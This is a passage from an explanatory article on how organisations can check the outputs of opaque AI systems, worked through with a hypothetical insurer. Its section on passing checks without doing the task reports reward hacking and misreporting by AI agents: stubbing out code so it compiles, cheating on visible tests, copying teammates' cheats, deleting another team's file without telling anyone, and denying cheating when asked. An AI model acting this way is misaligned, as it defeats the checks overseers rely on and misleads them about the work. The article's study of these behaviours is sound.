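# Human validation of black-box AI outcomes in organisations

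## What a black-box system is and what it means to answer for its results

A black-box AI system is one whose outputs people can see but whose route from input to output they cannot follow. Hospitals, armies and public agencies use these systems, and companies use them in decisions about credit, jobs and insurance. Human validation of AI outcomes means that people check a system's outputs, usually because nobody can check how the system produced them.

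A hypothetical insurer receives 10,000 claims a month. An AI system recommends paying or refusing each one, and 4 percent of its recommendations, or 400 a month, are wrong. The insurer's two reviewers each have 135 hours a month for checking. A proper check of one claim, with the file and the policy open, takes six minutes.

### Why even the makers cannot follow the system

Most AI systems that people call black boxes are neural networks. A network turns its input, such as a claim form, into numbers and passes them through many layers of small units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by stored weights, adds up the results and passes on a new number. A training program, rather than a person, sets the weights by adjusting them gradually over a very large number of examples until the outputs are right often enough. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Alex Mallen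 of the safety organisation Redwood Research likened this to growing a system rather than designing its specific behaviours. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* says of large language models, the networks that power chatbots, that "nobody really knows how they work internally".

The makers of a black-box system can inspect every multiplication it performs, but Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, gives two reasons why this does not amount to understanding. There are too many operations for anyone to survey, and a person cannot easily interpret a single one. For example, an engineer can look up that a certain neuron produced 0.37 on an insurance claim, but cannot tell from that number that the policy had lapsed.

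Some researchers now think that single neurons are more readable than this. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) estimates that roughly 90 percent of the neurons in one open language model have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative outputs separately. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the figure depends on the threshold for what counts as one job. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the sampled cases. It also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons.

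The number of parts is a harder problem. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) switched off all but the most active neurons in a model and found that a small share of them was nearly enough to maintain the quality of its predictions. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) ran a similar test on 23 open models and found that larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number. The largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family needed about twenty times as many neurons per token (a word or a piece of one) as the smallest. So even if most neurons make sense one at a time, a person who wants to trace one output has more of them to read in a large model than in a small one.

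Two leading laboratories have adopted less ambitious goals for interpretability research. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it was moving away from attempts to reverse-engineer whole models. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic, towards work that can help with safety within about 18 months. Some of the newer tools are still useful. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that translates a model's internal numbers into readable text, and which helped the researchers audit a model before release. The training method rewards text from which a second model can rebuild the numbers. It does not directly reward text that is true to what the model was doing,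 so a fluent translation still needs confirmation from another source. An insurer cannot yet rely on such tools to explain why the system recommended refusing a particular claim.

Opacity also makes mistakes hard to foresee. Buijsman gives the example of Tesla's driving software, which mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed cars on the motorway. Nobody could have predicted that error by inspecting the software's weights. People generally find such errors by testing a system extensively, or by using it.

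### Opacity and secrecy

Sometimes outsiders cannot see into a system because somebody has chosen to keep it secret. In June 2026, Cofone's *The Black Box is Usually a Choice* distinguished this deliberate secrecy from technical complexity and from a literacy gap, where a statistician could understand the system but the people it affects, and their lawyers, could not. A literacy gap calls for an expert who can interpret the system, but when the obstacle is secrecy, someone needs to ask what exactly a given disclosure would harm.

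Cofone's main case is nH Predict, a tool that a subsidiary of the American health insurer UnitedHealth used to predict how long elderly patients would need care after a hospital stay. UnitedHealth fought for years to limit what it had to disclose about the tool. In March 2026 a federal court in Minnesota ordered the company to produce policies, training materials, employee performance records and documents on how its internal AI review board worked, but did not ask it to publish source code. Much of what an outsider would want to know about the tool was in ordinary company records.

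Cofone grants that vendors' concern for their secrets is often legitimate in competitive consumer markets. But a vendor can disclose the system's error rate, and how many people in each group it turned down, without revealing source code. An independent auditor can read more sensitive material under a non-disclosure agreement. If the invented insurer bought its system from a vendor, the vendor may truthfully reply that nobody can say why the network scored a claim as it did. Since people can count a system's errors without understanding how it works, the vendor is not excused from saying how often the network is wrong, for which kinds of claim, and how anyone found out.

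### The model, the output and the decision

Interpretability is a property of a model, the degree to which people can understand how it arrives at its outputs. An explanation is an account of why a particular output or decision came about, and an output and the decision based on it can have different explanations. Suppose the system recommends refusing an insurance claim and the insurer refuses it. Explaining the output would mean identifying what in the claim led the system to recommend refusal, while explaining the decision means saying why the insurer refused. A reviewer who read the file and saw that the policy had lapsed two weeks before the loss can fully explain the decision, regardless of how the system reached its recommendation. A reviewer who only clicked "approve" on the recommendation has no such reason to give, and a reason made up afterwards would not explain how the decision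 came about.

Buijsman builds on this difference, using an arrangement at a health insurance company that Zerilli and colleagues described earlier. An AI system scores each claim, and the company automatically pays those that score high enough. All other claims go to an employee, who evaluates them without AI assistance and pays a sizeable portion of them. An employee therefore makes every refusal and can give the reasons for it, though the network remains opaque. The invented insurer has a harder problem, because its system recommends refusals as well as payments, and a reviewer who sees "refuse" may never form reasons of their own.

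### Who answers, to whom and for what

Accountability is the duty of a named person or body to answer for a result to someone who can question it and impose consequences. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), a study of European governance, treats it as a relation between an actor and a forum, which may be a superior, a court, an audit office or a journalist. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. These need not be formal penalties. Many ombudsmen cannot punish anyone, yet they can be very effective in getting people redress. For Bovens, the possibility of consequences separates being held to account from merely handing over information.

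Openness alone does not meet this standard. The insurer could publish its error rate every month and still be accountable to no one, if no particular body had the task of reading the figure and questioning the insurer about it. The AI system cannot be the actor, because nobody can fine it, dismiss it or make it justify itself. The head of claims might answer to the board for the month's 400 errors, while the company answers to an ombudsman or a court for one customer's refusal. Telling either forum that "the system recommended it" explains what happened but does not justify relying on the recommendation.

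On this account, the actor has to explain its own conduct. An insurer can describe much of that without examining the network's inner workings: why it chose the system, how it tested it, who looked at the claim and what they saw. Philosophers disagree about whether this is enough if the network itself remains unexplained.

A forum also needs standards to judge by. Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi (2023) define accountability in AI as answerability and include standards among its seven features, along with the agent and the forum. Without a standard, an ombudsman could not tell a wrong refusal from one the customer merely disliked.

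### Checking a case and checking the record

An outcome check compares an output, or what followed from it, with a standard that does not depend on the system. For example, the insurer could give a claim to an experienced assessor who has not seen the network's recommendation. The assessor's verdict would be the reference decision, the answer that people treat as correct when they count errors. Saying that 4 percent of the insurer's recommendations are "wrong" means that 4 percent differ from the reference decision. Running a claim through the same network twice or looking at the network's confidence score is not an outcome check, because both rely on the system itself.

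Such a check can concern one case or the system's whole record, and neither kind can replace the other. A case-level check establishes whether the recommendation on one claim was right, so that an error can be corrected for that customer. It reveals next to nothing about the other 9,999 claims. A system-level check compares many outputs with their reference decisions, or looks for patterns across them, and yields a rate, such as 96 percent right overall and perhaps much less for some kinds of claim. That rate is little help to a customer whose claim is among the 400 the system got wrong. Buijsman's related point about transparency is that information about a system's goals, performance and biases helps people to object to the system as a whole, but they will find it hard to challenge a decision about themselves without the reasoning behind it.

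The nH Predict case contains evidence of both kinds. A US Senate inquiry found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once the system was in use, which no single patient's file could have shown. The increase does not prove that the denials were wrong, but Cofone treats such figures as a reason to investigate further. According to the lawsuit, patients who appealed won about nine times in ten, but fewer than one in five hundred appealed. Each successful appeal corrected one case, and together they suggest a problem with the system. Their success rate does not measure the system's error rate, however, because patients with strong cases may have been more likely to appeal.

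The insurer can review a recommendation before it takes effect, while the refusal letter is still a draft, or afterwards, through appeals and monthly samples. Reviewing it beforehand can spare the customer harm but causes a delay. A later review can draw on what has happened since, but by then someone may have gone months without money they were owed. The health insurer in Buijsman's example uses both approaches. An employee decides every possible refusal before it goes out, and the company regularly checks the automatic payments afterwards.

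### Review and rubber-stamping

Human review is a person's examination of an AI output, before or after it takes effect, with real power to change it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024), which covers the wider task of supervising AI systems, warns against "pseudo-options", where a person only seems able to influence the system. Its examples are a stop button that does not work and a workplace that ignores the person's actions by default. Management targets can have a similar effect. The news outlet STAT found that managers told clinical staff to keep patients' rehabilitation stays within 1 percent of nH Predict's forecasts. That target leaves clinicians very little room to act when they disagree with a forecast.

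Rubber-stamping means approving outputs without an examination that could have led to rejection. It can happen because reviewers lack power or time, or because of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite available evidence against it. Many experiments have documented this bias.

A rubber stamp and a careful approval look the same from the outside because both end in a signature. Two rates help distinguish them. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers correct, and the false-overturn rate is the share of right outputs that they wrongly change. If the insurer's reviewers corrected 100 of the 400 wrong recommendations, their catch rate would be 25 percent. If they also changed 96 of the 9,600 right ones, their false-overturn rate would be 1 percent, but the month's reviews would have removed only four errors on balance. The insurer cannot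 see which errors its reviewers missed. One remedy is the planted error, a known wrong output that the insurer places among real cases to test whether reviewers notice it.

Properly checking all 10,000 claims would take 1,000 hours a month, and the two reviewers have 270 between them. If they signed off every claim in that time, they would spend about a minute and a half on each. The insurer therefore has to decide whether it needs to know how the system works or only how often, and where, the system is wrong. It also has to decide what its reviewers must do in the hours they have for their approval to be more than a formality.

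## Finding out whether the outcomes can be checked

Before an organisation relies on outcome checks, it has to find out whether anyone can check its outcomes and how much a check would prove. *Beyond Explainability* (Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel, 2025) calls for regulators to put more weight on validation, by which it means ensuring that a system's outputs are reliable, consistent and robust. It leaves open how far anyone can assess this, which depends heavily on the use. A computer can fully verify a mathematical proof, but a lender that rejects an applicant never learns whether that person would have repaid.

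An organisation can classify a use of AI by first writing down what would show that a single output was wrong. It can then find out who would see that evidence, how long it would take to arrive, and whether it would arrive for every output or only some. The check may be complete, partial, delayed or one-sided, and experts sometimes disagree about what counts as a correct output. Many uses have more than one of these problems.

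### Complete checks

A check is complete if it determines whether each output meets a stated standard. The clearest cases come from mathematics. A person or an AI system can write a mathematical statement and its proof as code in the programming language Lean. A small core program, the kernel, accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules. When OpenAI released ten results with Lean proofs in August, SiliconANGLE (2026) noted that the kernel's yes-or-no result removes the need to trust the model that wrote the proof.

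On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released an AI-found proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, along with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. The conjecture concerns optimisation problems such as dividing a network in two so that as many links as possible run between the parts. It implies that for many such problems, doing even slightly better than a standard approximation method is NP-hard, which computer scientists take to mean that no fast method exists. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that no human appeared to have understood the proof yet. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked for years towards a proof, found the paper impossible to read without AI help and called its central construction "alien craziness". The Lean version gave mathematicians good grounds to accept the result before any of them understood the argument or the workings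 of the model that found it.

People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches what they meant, because the kernel checks only that the proof proves the statement in the code. If someone translates a theorem about a certain kind of network but defines that kind so strictly that no network fits, the kernel will still accept a valid proof. Johan Commelin, who directs the organisation behind a large library of Lean proofs, told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that human experts need to read the Lean code to rule this out. Commelin added, without having confirmed it first-hand, that some formal versions in the October release seemed to prove weaker statements than the papers did, or only parts of them.

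Checking the translation is much less work than reading the proofs. For the August release, noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes a file that lists twelve main formal statements and the axioms behind each, so a reader has twelve statements to check instead of 249 pages. The axioms are also worth checking, because a valid proof can still rest on an assumption that nobody would accept.

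The October release also shows how quickly the work of checking grows without a formal version. By October 9, OpenAI had Lean versions for about 42 percent of the papers, and it had withdrawn three papers over a misplaced minus sign. Mihalis Dafermos, an expert on the mathematics of black holes, told Quanta Magazine that several papers in the field were so vague that no one could verify them or even point to a specific flaw. OpenAI warns in its notes, quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), that some results without a Lean version "could have issues".

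Few business tasks can be checked this easily, but parts of them can. If an AI system draws up a hospital roster, a simple program can confirm that every shift has a nurse and that no nurse works two shifts at once. The program can't check a rule that nobody wrote down, such as never leaving a new nurse alone at night. For the invented insurer, once someone has established the loss and the policy terms, a program can recompute the payout on all 10,000 claims. A person then has to read the rules carefully once, and again whenever they change.

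### Partial checks

Most software does not meet this standard. A software test runs part of a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one, so it covers only the behaviour that somebody thought to test.

In May 2026, Jarred Sumner ran an unusually large trial of this kind. He used Anthropic's model Claude to translate Bun, the popular toolkit he created for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig into another, Rust. Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that about 64 copies of Claude worked at a time, and that translating the 535,496 lines of Zig took 11 days. The change added more than a million lines. Sumner read many of them, but relied heavily on the existing tests and on other copies of Claude instructed to look for faults.

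Bun's developers had written the tests in TypeScript, a different language from both the old program and the new one, so the same tests could check both. On one version of Linux, the suite had 60,624 tests with almost 1.4 million individual comparisons. Sumner merged the new code only after every test had passed on six platforms, with none deleted or skipped. He also confirmed by hand that the tests were really running.

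Even so, the translation broke at least 19 things that had worked before, all of which the team has since fixed. In one case, Claude left a placeholder number in the code, which cut the number of long file names Bun could hold from 8.4 million to about 270,000. Some real projects were large enough to hit the new limit. In another, a necessary step was inside a kind of self-check that Rust removes from the finished product, so the failure appeared only in the version released to users.

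Sumner's team had run the tests on every change to the old Zig version, which still contained at least 128 bugs that the new version fixes. Passing the tests was therefore good evidence that the two versions behaved alike in the cases tested, but much weaker evidence that either was free of bugs.

Other checks filled some of the gaps. The team now constantly tests Bun's parsers, the parts that read code and data files, with machine-generated inputs. 100 billion runs had led to about 15 proposed fixes. Anthropic also put the Rust version into Claude Code, its programming tool, in June, and Willison (2026) found a matching version number in an installed copy. Everyday use reaches situations that no tester imagined, but users then run into the faults.

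The insurer could test its system in a similar way, on a few hundred old claims that experienced assessors have already decided. A good score would be some evidence that the system handles claims like those well, but if they were all for thefts and burst pipes, it would be very little evidence of how the system handles storm damage. The insurer should therefore list the kinds of claim its test leaves out, such as those for new products or unusually large sums, and have people review more of them.

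### Delayed checks

Sometimes the evidence is reliable but arrives late. Suppose a lender uses an AI system to approve 1,000 three-year loans a month. A default will show that an approval went badly, but the borrower may not default until the thirtieth month. By the time the first month's loans end, the lender will have made about 36,000 loans on the system's advice.

Young loans also look safer than old ones. If 1 percent of borrowers default within six months and 6 percent by the end of the term, a six-month-old batch will seem six times better than a finished one even if the system has not improved. The lender has to compare batches at the same age. It also has to record which version of the system approved each loan. If the vendor updates its software twice a year, each version will be replaced long before the loans it approved mature, so the lender will only have complete figures for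 versions it no longer uses.

The lender can get an earlier answer in two ways. It can watch for warning signs, such as a missed payment in the first three months, provided its older records show that these predict default. Or it can run the new system on applications from several years ago and compare the recommendations with what happened. That takes days rather than years, but the borrowers lived in a different economy and the records cover only people who received loans. Until it has better evidence, the lender can limit the damage by keeping the first loans small or few.

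The insurer has the same difficulty with some of its payments. An investigator may uncover a fraudulent claim a year after the company paid it, so last month's payments will look more accurate than they were.

### One-sided checks

Some decisions prevent the evidence needed to check them from ever appearing. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this the selective labels problem, where labels are the recorded outcomes used to train or test a system. Their main example is bail. The court finds out whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases them, so nobody learns whether a detained defendant would have returned.

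One-sided evidence makes strict systems look good. A lender that refused everyone except its safest applicants would see hardly any defaults, but its figures would not show how many creditworthy people it had turned away. Similarly, the insurer learns about a wrong refusal mainly when the customer appeals, and in the nH Predict case hardly anyone did.

A lender can recover some of the missing evidence by approving a few randomly chosen applicants it would otherwise have refused. Suppose it lends $1,000 each to 100 of them, earning $100 on each loan that is repaid and losing $600 on each default. If 80 repay and 20 default, it earns $8,000 and loses $12,000. For a net cost of $4,000, it has learned that roughly four in five refused applicants would have repaid, but that lending to all of them would still have lost money. The lender breaks even when one borrower in seven defaults. If the self-employed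 applicants among the 100 default less often than that, the system may be wrong to refuse people like them, although a sample this small can only suggest it.

The lender has to choose at random which refusals to reverse. If loan officers chose, they would naturally pick promising applicants, and the results would make the other refused applicants look better than they are. The lender can still vary the odds, for example by approving one in ten of those who narrowly missed the cut-off and one in a hundred of the others. To work out the overall rate, it then counts each person approved from the first group as ten and each from the second as a hundred.

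The loans also harm some borrowers. In the example, 20 people end up with a debt they can't repay, and some of them would have been better off if the lender had refused them. A lender can reduce this harm by keeping the loans small or leaving out the applicants most likely to be harmed, but it learns nothing about the people it leaves out.

The insurer can get its evidence more easily, because the facts that decide a claim already exist. Whether the policy was in force on the day of the fire does not depend on what the insurer decides. Each month, the insurer can have an assessor decide 100 randomly chosen refusals again, without seeing the system's recommendation. At six minutes each, this takes ten of the reviewers' 270 hours. If the assessor would have paid eight of the 100 claims, about 8 percent of all refusals are probably wrong, including those of customers who never complained, and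 the insurer can pay those eight people what it owes them. But the assessor will repeat the system's mistake if evidence is missing from the file. For example, a customer who gave up halfway may never have sent the photograph that proves the damage. Some of these checks will need a phone call and take much longer than six minutes.

Courts cannot release dangerous defendants at random, so Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a method called contraction, which relies on some decision-makers being more lenient than others. Say one judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and another releases 80. The researcher has the system rank the lenient judge's 90 by risk, removes the ten ranked riskiest and counts how many of the remaining 80 failed to return to court. If fewer of them failed to return than of the stricter judge's 80, the system chose better than that judge at the same release rate. The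 comparison is fair only if cases reach the judges more or less at random, and it cannot show what the ten people whom even the lenient judge detained would have done. A lender whose loan officers differ in strictness could try the same method.

### Contested standards

All of this assumes that people would recognise the right answer if they saw it. In *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021) followed managers at a large American hospital as they evaluated five medical AI tools. Each tool had scored well against labels from qualified experts, but none met expectations when the hospital tried it. The managers examined the labels and found that they recorded experts' conclusions on questions where the knowledge itself was uncertain. The labels did not capture how experts worked through that uncertainty in daily practice.

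When experts disagree, an error rate can depend considerably on whose verdicts are used to measure it. Suppose two of the insurer's assessors separately judge the same 100 claims and disagree on ten. The system agrees with the first assessor on 96. It could agree with the second on 86 to 94, depending on how many of its four mismatches with the first are among the ten disputed claims. If the insurer used the second assessor's verdicts as its reference decisions, its 400 errors a month would become between 600 and 1,400, even though the system and the claims were the same.

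Before quoting an error rate, the insurer should have two people judge a sample of claims independently. The system's mistakes are fairly clear on claims where the two agree. Disagreements between them raise questions of policy, such as how careful a customer must be with a house key. Somebody with authority should settle these questions in writing, rather than average the two verdicts, which would hide the disagreement.

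Consistent labels can still measure the wrong thing. Buijsman discusses a system that scores people's criminality from photographs of their faces. It might do well on a technical accuracy test, even though expert knowledge suggests that the shape of a face doesn't indicate criminality. An insurer training a fraud detector could make a similar but less obvious error if its "fraud" label really records which customers its investigators chose to pursue.

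### Passing the check without doing the task

A check is most informative when nothing has pushed the system towards passing it. Training favours outputs that score well, so it doesn't favour honest work over a shortcut that scores equally well, and the shortcut is often easier to find. Researchers call the result reward hacking. Instructions can have a similar effect. When Sumner told Claude to get all of Bun's parts to compile (turn into a runnable program without error messages), Claude replaced some of the faulty functions with empty stand-ins. This removed the error messages, but it also removed what the functions were meant to do. Sumner changed the instructions, and within a few hours the problem had stopped.

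*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. When told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent of the agents cheated in the first round, before seeing anyone else's work. Among agents that rarely cheated when alone, 94 percent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34 percent cheated. A company that runs several agents on one project should therefore also remove rejected cheats from the shared record.

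In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Each rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheated on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. Tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary all counted as cheating (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). For example, one agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

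| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Four models with freely downloadable weights scored between 16.6 and 44.1 percent. Small gaps in the table mean little, because each rate comes from a limited number of runs. Claude Opus 5.5's true rate, for instance, could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. The gap between the highest and lowest rates is far too large to be chance. These rates do not carry over directly to other work, so the insurer cannot conclude that a system built on Claude Opus 5.5 would cheat on 4.1 percent of its claims.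 They are a reason to ask a vendor which model its product uses and how the vendor looked for cheating.

Asking the model is not a reliable way to find out. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that all five OpenAI and Anthropic models it had tested on cybersecurity tasks had tried to cheat. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) adds that most would not admit it when asked. *最新安全评估报告*, by the Chinese technology writer 茄子 (2026), gives cheating rates from 7.8 percent of attempts for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4. Reading the models' written reasoning did not reveal every case either. The institute's staff review the test runs by hand before publishing any scores. They caution that this cheating does not imply a human-like intention to deceive.

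There is less evidence from everyday use. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents. An AI classifier labelled 217 of them as reward hacking and 45 as tampering with tests. Nobody has verified the reports, and they come only from users who noticed something wrong, so they can't be used to estimate how often agents misbehave.

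The check on a system can weaken even if the system is not an agent. Suppose the insurer's vendor retrains the network each quarter and treats a refusal as correct unless the customer wins an appeal. Younger customers appeal half of their wrong refusals, and older customers appeal one in fifty. If all those appeals succeed, 100 wrong refusals in each group produce 50 recorded errors among younger customers and two among older customers. The training will push the network towards refusing older customers, and the recorded error rate will fall while the real one rises.

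The usual protection is to keep part of the check away from the system and its makers. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. The insurer can likewise keep the claims on which its own assessors have given blind verdicts out of the vendor's training data. Someone should also look at a few outputs that passed, since any that cheated the check successfully will be among them. Even with a proof checker, if the same AI system writes both the formal statement and the proof, it can pass by proving something easier, and only a person who reads the statement will notice.

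### Placing a new use

The following questions place a new use in a class. They work best for one kind of output at a time.

1. Would two qualified people, working separately from the same file, usually give the same answer? If not, the standard is contested, and the organisation has to settle it before any error rate means much.
2. Can a program or a person test every output now against rules that somebody has already written down? Then the check is complete, and the remaining job is to make sure the rules say what the organisation wants.
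3. Does the check cover only some situations, or only some properties of the output? It is partial, and somebody should list what it misses.
4. How many more decisions will the system make before the outcome of the first one is known? If the number is large, the check is delayed, and the organisation needs an early warning sign or a slower start.
5. Does the evidence appear only after one of the possible decisions? The check is one-sided. Deciding a random few cases differently, or afresh, will supply some of what is missing.
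6. Has the system, or anyone who trains it, had access to the check or a reason to aim at it? Whatever the class, a good result then counts for less until the system has also passed a check that its makers have not seen.

The insurer would answer these questions differently for different parts of the same claim. The sum payable can be checked completely. Fraud among the paid claims comes to light late, if at all. People disagree about whether a customer took "reasonable care" of a stolen bicycle, and wrong refusals are the least likely errors to come to light by themselves. A program can take over the arithmetic, which leaves the reviewers more time for the refusals.

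## Whether checked outcomes are enough without an explanation

Even if the insurer finds a way to check its outcomes and the results are good, a refused customer or a board member may still ask how the system reaches its recommendations, and nobody can tell them. Philosophers disagree about whether this should stop an organisation from using such a system for important decisions.

### The case for relying on outcomes

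The argument for relying on outcomes has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An organisation is accountable for a system's results if it can show that they are good enough and corrects them when they are not.
2. Outcome checks can show whether the results are good enough and which of them need correcting.
3. An organisation can therefore be accountable for the results without being able to interpret the system.

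Some critics reply that an organisation owes people more than good results. Others doubt that checks alone can ensure good results or correct bad ones.

Buijsman connects the argument with the philosopher John Rawls's idea of imperfect procedural justice. On this view, a criminal trial procedure is just if it reaches the right verdict often enough, even though it sometimes convicts innocent people, and a verdict is justified if the court followed the procedure consistently. By the same reasoning, the insurer could tell a wrongly refused customer that it had applied the same sound procedure to them as to everyone else.

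Medicine offers the best-known support for relying on outcomes. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and nobody is sure why lithium steadies mood. Explanations have also misled doctors. For many years surgeons treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as they could, because a plausible theory implied that this would stop the cancer from returning. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was wrong. In 2019 the philosopher Alex London argued that we should not hold AI to a higher standard than the rest of medicine. Buijsman reports that London thinks putting explainability ahead of accuracy is unwarranted where the underlying causes are poorly understood, because a less accurate system leaves some diseases undiagnosed and sends other patients for unnecessary tests.

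The strength of the analogy with lithium depends on how well the AI has been tested. Doctors can rely on lithium because researchers compared patients who took it with patients who did not. A vendor's score on old records is much weaker evidence. The analogy also suits insurance less well than medicine, because an insurer wrote its own policy terms and does not have to discover why they entitle someone to money.

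Durán and Jongsma gave the argument a more exact form in 2021, which they called computational reliabilism. Reliabilism is the view that people are justified in believing something if it comes from a process that usually gives true results, even if they can't explain the process. In their example, a system sets chemotherapy doses, and a doctor may trust the dose because the system is reliable. The theory "makes no attempts to solve" the system's opacity (quoted in Buijsman).

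However, they treat a high test score as only one sign that a system is reliable. People must also have specified, coded, used and maintained the system properly, and the evidence for this includes formal methods, the skill of the experts involved and the research practices of the field. By that standard, the insurer would need more than its 96 percent figure. It would also have to show, for example, that experienced assessors had helped to define a correct refusal, and that nobody was using the system on products it had never been tested on. Even then, Buijsman distinguishes between being justified in believing an output and being justified in acting on it when someone else would be harmed by a mistake.

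Krishnan (2020) argued that three problems interpretability is supposed to solve can each be solved another way. According to Buijsman, the first is that decision-makers need a justification for relying on an output, which Krishnan thinks reliability provides. The second is discrimination, which people can detect by comparing outcomes across groups. The third is how to reconcile a person's judgement with a system's output when the two conflict. Krishnan suggests it is enough to know which features, or pieces of information about the case, the system considered.

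The insurer can test the solution for discrimination. Suppose 2,000 of its 10,000 monthly claims come from customers who filled in the form in a second language, and these account for 160 of the 400 errors. The error rate is then 8 percent for them and 3 percent for everyone else. The insurer can find this gap without looking inside the network, but it needs a fairly large sample. A random sample of 100 claims would include about 20 from second-language customers, with one or two errors among them, and a difference that small could easily be chance. The comparison also doesn't show why the gap exists. The network may handle unusual phrasing badly, or these customers may send incomplete files more often.

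Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel classify systems by whether their outputs are valid and whether people can explain them. A simple statistical formula for managing stock can be both. Many deep neural networks are valid but opaque, and Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel recommend validation before and after release, outside audits and liability for harm for these systems. They would keep an explainable system out of high-stakes use until it is fully validated, and they think some opaque systems with unreliable outputs should be banned. They also warn that validation "must not become a justification for perpetuating opacity", and want developers to invest in explainability where the cost is reasonable and the benefit significant.

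This classification is easiest to apply once the evidence is available. Until its first three-year loans mature, a lender with a new opaque system has neither validation nor an explanation to rely on.

### Accurate systems and accurate decisions

In most high-stakes uses, a person makes the final decision using the system's output. Buijsman argues that the system's accuracy therefore does not determine how accurate the decisions will be, and cites experiments in which people ignored good advice or followed bad advice.

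Review can reduce accuracy considerably even if reviewers rarely disagree with the system. If the insurer's reviewers catch 100 of the 400 errors but wrongly overturn 3 percent of the correct decisions rather than 1 percent, they add 288 errors, leaving 588 wrong decisions for the month. Review then lowers the accuracy of the decisions customers receive from the network's 96 percent to about 94 percent.

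Someone who favours outcome checks can accept this and check the reviewers' decisions instead of the system's recommendations. The insurer would draw its blind sample from claims the reviewers have already decided, and count the errors there. Buijsman accepts that if an opaque system still leads to better results after people have used it, there is no outcome-based argument for replacing it with a less accurate process that people can explain. The objection is mainly a reason to measure the whole process. It supports explanations only if they help reviewers decide better. Buijsman expects good explanations to do this, but acknowledges that the evidence is limited.

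A prediction can also match recorded outcomes and still be unsafe to use for a decision. Rich Caruana and colleagues reported in 2015 on a neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die. It was more accurate than the alternatives, but it ranked patients with asthma as lower risk than others. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment kept many of them alive. The prediction was right for patients who received that treatment, but a hospital that used it to decide who could safely go home might have sent away some of the people who most needed care. The team preferred a less accurate model whose workings they could read and adjust.

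A hospital should test a system on the decision it is meant to support, but first somebody has to notice that predicting deaths under normal care is different from deciding who needs care. Accuracy figures from the same hospitals' records would not have revealed the difference. Someone who could read the model would have had a good chance of spotting the odd result for asthma and asking about it.

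### Correcting a mistake without knowing its cause

If a customer shows that the insurer misread a date, the insurer can correct the mistake without explaining the network. The customer only needs to know what data the network used. But Buijsman points out that people can accept all the facts and still dispute the reasoning. A customer whose bicycle was stolen may agree that she locked it to a wooden fence and argue that this was reasonable care. She can only make that argument if she knows that the fence was the problem.

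Henin and Le Métayer proposed a way around this in 2021. The customer would suggest a different rule for such cases, and the organisation would test it against the rule the system follows. If the new rule did better overall, the organisation would have a reason to change the decision. Buijsman thinks this is a useful way to challenge the system as a whole, but doubts that it works well for opaque systems, because nobody knows exactly where their dividing lines are. The customer could show that another system would have paid her, but not what the insurer's system had got wrong.

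Finding the cause of an error also helps prevent the next one. Sometimes the pattern is obvious, as when Tesla's software mistook an orange moon for a traffic light. Many errors are subtler, and Buijsman thinks explanations could lead to more precise repairs, but concedes that this may be "wishful thinking". Engineers have few ways to repair a neural network apart from retraining it on more or different data. They can sometimes change the internal parts that cause a behaviour, but the side effects are hard to predict.

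Outcome checks can still show which kinds of claim go wrong and whether a repair has worked. Without knowing the cause, the insurer may have to try several repairs, and the system may wrongly refuse more claims in the meantime. The insurer can protect customers without an explanation by taking the affected claims away from the system.

### What an organisation owes the person affected

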